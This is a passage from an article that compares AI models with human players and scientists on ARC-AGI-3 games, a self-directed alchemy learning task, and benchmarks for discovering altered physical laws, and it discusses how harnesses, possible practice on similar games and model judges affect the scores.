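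| Effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were the same in both columns. With the standard harness, more reasoning per move generally helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much each time. The score with no reasoning is an odd exception. When its earlier reasoning was available, Astra did almost perfectly at every setting. The standard score therefore reflects both how well Astra could learn a game and how well it could write notes for its own later use. It wrote these notes in shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

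The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A person who forgot after every move why they had made it, and had only brief notes to go by, would be much like the amnesic patients who rely on notebooks. OpenAI's settings make the comparison fairer in this respect, but they may also favour the model, which can keep a long and exact record, whereas the participants had no scratch pad. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and holds that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it.

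Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill on the known game came from the harness's builders. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, rules out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's two settings meet this condition.

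With those settings and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out players who got stuck, so Astra did better than the typical successful player. Once the best models have figured out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve.

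### Had the models practised?

A strong score in a new game is less impressive if the model has trained on thousands like it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games without having any of the secret ones. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning checked for this with a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

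Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used. A similar check of Astra would need games in a format that OpenAI had no reason to train on. The Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

The human players had relevant practice too. The Foundation did not select them for experience with puzzles, but many adults have played video games and know to try each key and see what moves. In *ARC-AGI-3* the Foundation argues that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The chess master's poor memory for random boards counts against the claim about humans. The games show that people can learn new rules quickly when the rules are built from ideas about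 objects and motion that people have used since infancy.

### Choosing what to learn

Each of the games has a hidden goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examined what people and models learn when they can pick their own goals. The human data came from 175 people who had played an alchemy game in an earlier study. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions to brew, picked two or four ingredients in order, and then learned whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contained parts of others, so solving one could help with the next.

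Players then took an unannounced test. They had to give the recipes for all six potions and for two new ones that they could work out from the others. Guessing would succeed once in 12 tries for a potion with two ingredients and once in 24 for one with four. People averaged 0.64 on the six familiar potions and only 0.15 on the two new ones. The standard deviation for the new potions was 0.26, larger than the average, which suggests that a minority worked them out while many got none right.

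Molinaro and colleagues ran each of five models through a text version 50 times. Most scored below people on both parts of the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had done better than people during the learning phase, but largely by brewing potions they had already solved, so they had learned few recipes by the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely. It got nearly all the familiar recipes right and came close to the human average on the new ones.

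GPT-5 had run with its reasoning at the lowest setting. When Molinaro and colleagues prompted it to think through each choice, it scored about as well as people on the new potions, although it still chose its goals in much the same way as before. The setting therefore partly explains its low first score. Repeating a solved potion is also reasonable if a player thinks the point of the game is to fill the flask, and nobody had told the people or the models to prepare for a test. People evidently wanted to learn the other recipes anyway, without extra pay.

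This difference in what players chose to do seems real for the models of 2025. But the scores on the new potions give little support to the idea that people readily go beyond what they have practised. Most people had learned much of what they needed and still failed to combine it.

### Worlds with altered laws

Several recent tests put models in simulated worlds with different physics, so that remembering a textbook is not enough. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a virtual room with balls and boxes that a model could push, throw and drop. The model could also design instruments, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. One of the 15 scenes had ordinary physics, and each of the others had one altered law. In one altered scene, two balls rose when they were close together.

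The prompt invited the model to explore freely and did not mention that anything might be unusual. A run counted as a discovery only if the model's report stated the law correctly, including the conditions under which it held, and supported every claim with recorded experiments. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), while eleven other models made none.

In one successful run, a stationary red ball began to move while Astra was holding a blue one. Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, and found that a constant force was driving the red ball north and that any push on either ball switched this force off for ten time units. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

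The difference between Astra and the rest is smaller when only the correctness of the law is counted. Astra got the law right in 19.0% of runs (eight) and Claude Opus 5 in 16.7% (seven). But the judge accepted the evidence in 97.6% of Astra's reports and in none of Opus 5's. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from the same company as Astra. Opus 5 also explored for about twice as long, so its reports may have contained more claims that could fail. Human experts would have to mark the same reports to establish how much of the difference comes from the judge.

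Astra often stopped before settling a question. It used about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 did not change this. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might differ and gave it a clue for each scene, it succeeded in 28.6% of runs. Part of the difficulty was therefore deciding that something deserved investigation, but most of the failures remained despite this help.

In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the models were told from the start that they had to find a law and that it might be unfamiliar. The test has 22 worlds of moving particles, with features such as forces that fade unusually fast or invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. A model chose where to place test particles, received noisy recordings of their paths and revised its theory over several rounds. It passed if its law predicted new paths with an error below 10%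 on a normalised scale and its explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1 against a physicist's marking guide.

| Share of worlds passed | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Best open model (Qwen3.5) | 4.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but did not give the best explanations, and its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on one kind of law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it. Opus 4.7 kept improving with more rounds, and did better when it chose its own experiments than when the researchers placed the particles at random. But both models failed in worlds where they had to infer something they could not see, such as a hidden kind of particle or an extra dimension.

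The third test, SciLaws-Bench, is closer to real science. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from research papers for *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* For half of the test, they changed each published equation, for example by adding a term, and built a simulator that followed the new version. A model could query the simulator a limited number of times. The model scored 50 for giving the published form, 75 for also finding most of the added terms and 100 for the complete law.

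GPT-6 averaged 72.5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7, and most other models scored near 50 or below. These are average marks, not percentages of laws found. A model would score near 50 by recognising the subject and supplying a known formula. To test how much memory could explain, Huang and colleagues asked the models for the original formulas without any data. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were reproduced by all fourteen models and 46 by none. Memory alone therefore cannot explain many of the results, and it cannot supply the new terms.

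None of these three studies includes people doing the same tasks among its main results. In SciLaws-Bench, five experts graded a sample of answers to check the judges, but nobody asked scientists to explore the simulators. It is therefore unknown whether 16.7% in the virtual room is low for a visitor who has no reason to doubt the laws of physics. People might also mistake a strange movement for a program fault and carry on.

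The other half of SciLaws-Bench offers an indirect comparison with scientists. Models received real data and had to find a formula that predicted unseen measurements. Here a score of 50 means the same accuracy as the best published formula, and a formula with half the error, by a typical measure, scores 75. GPT-6 averaged 51.3, about level with the scientists' formulas. But Huang and colleagues favoured problems where those formulas left room for improvement, and accuracy was only one of the requirements. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that does not exist.
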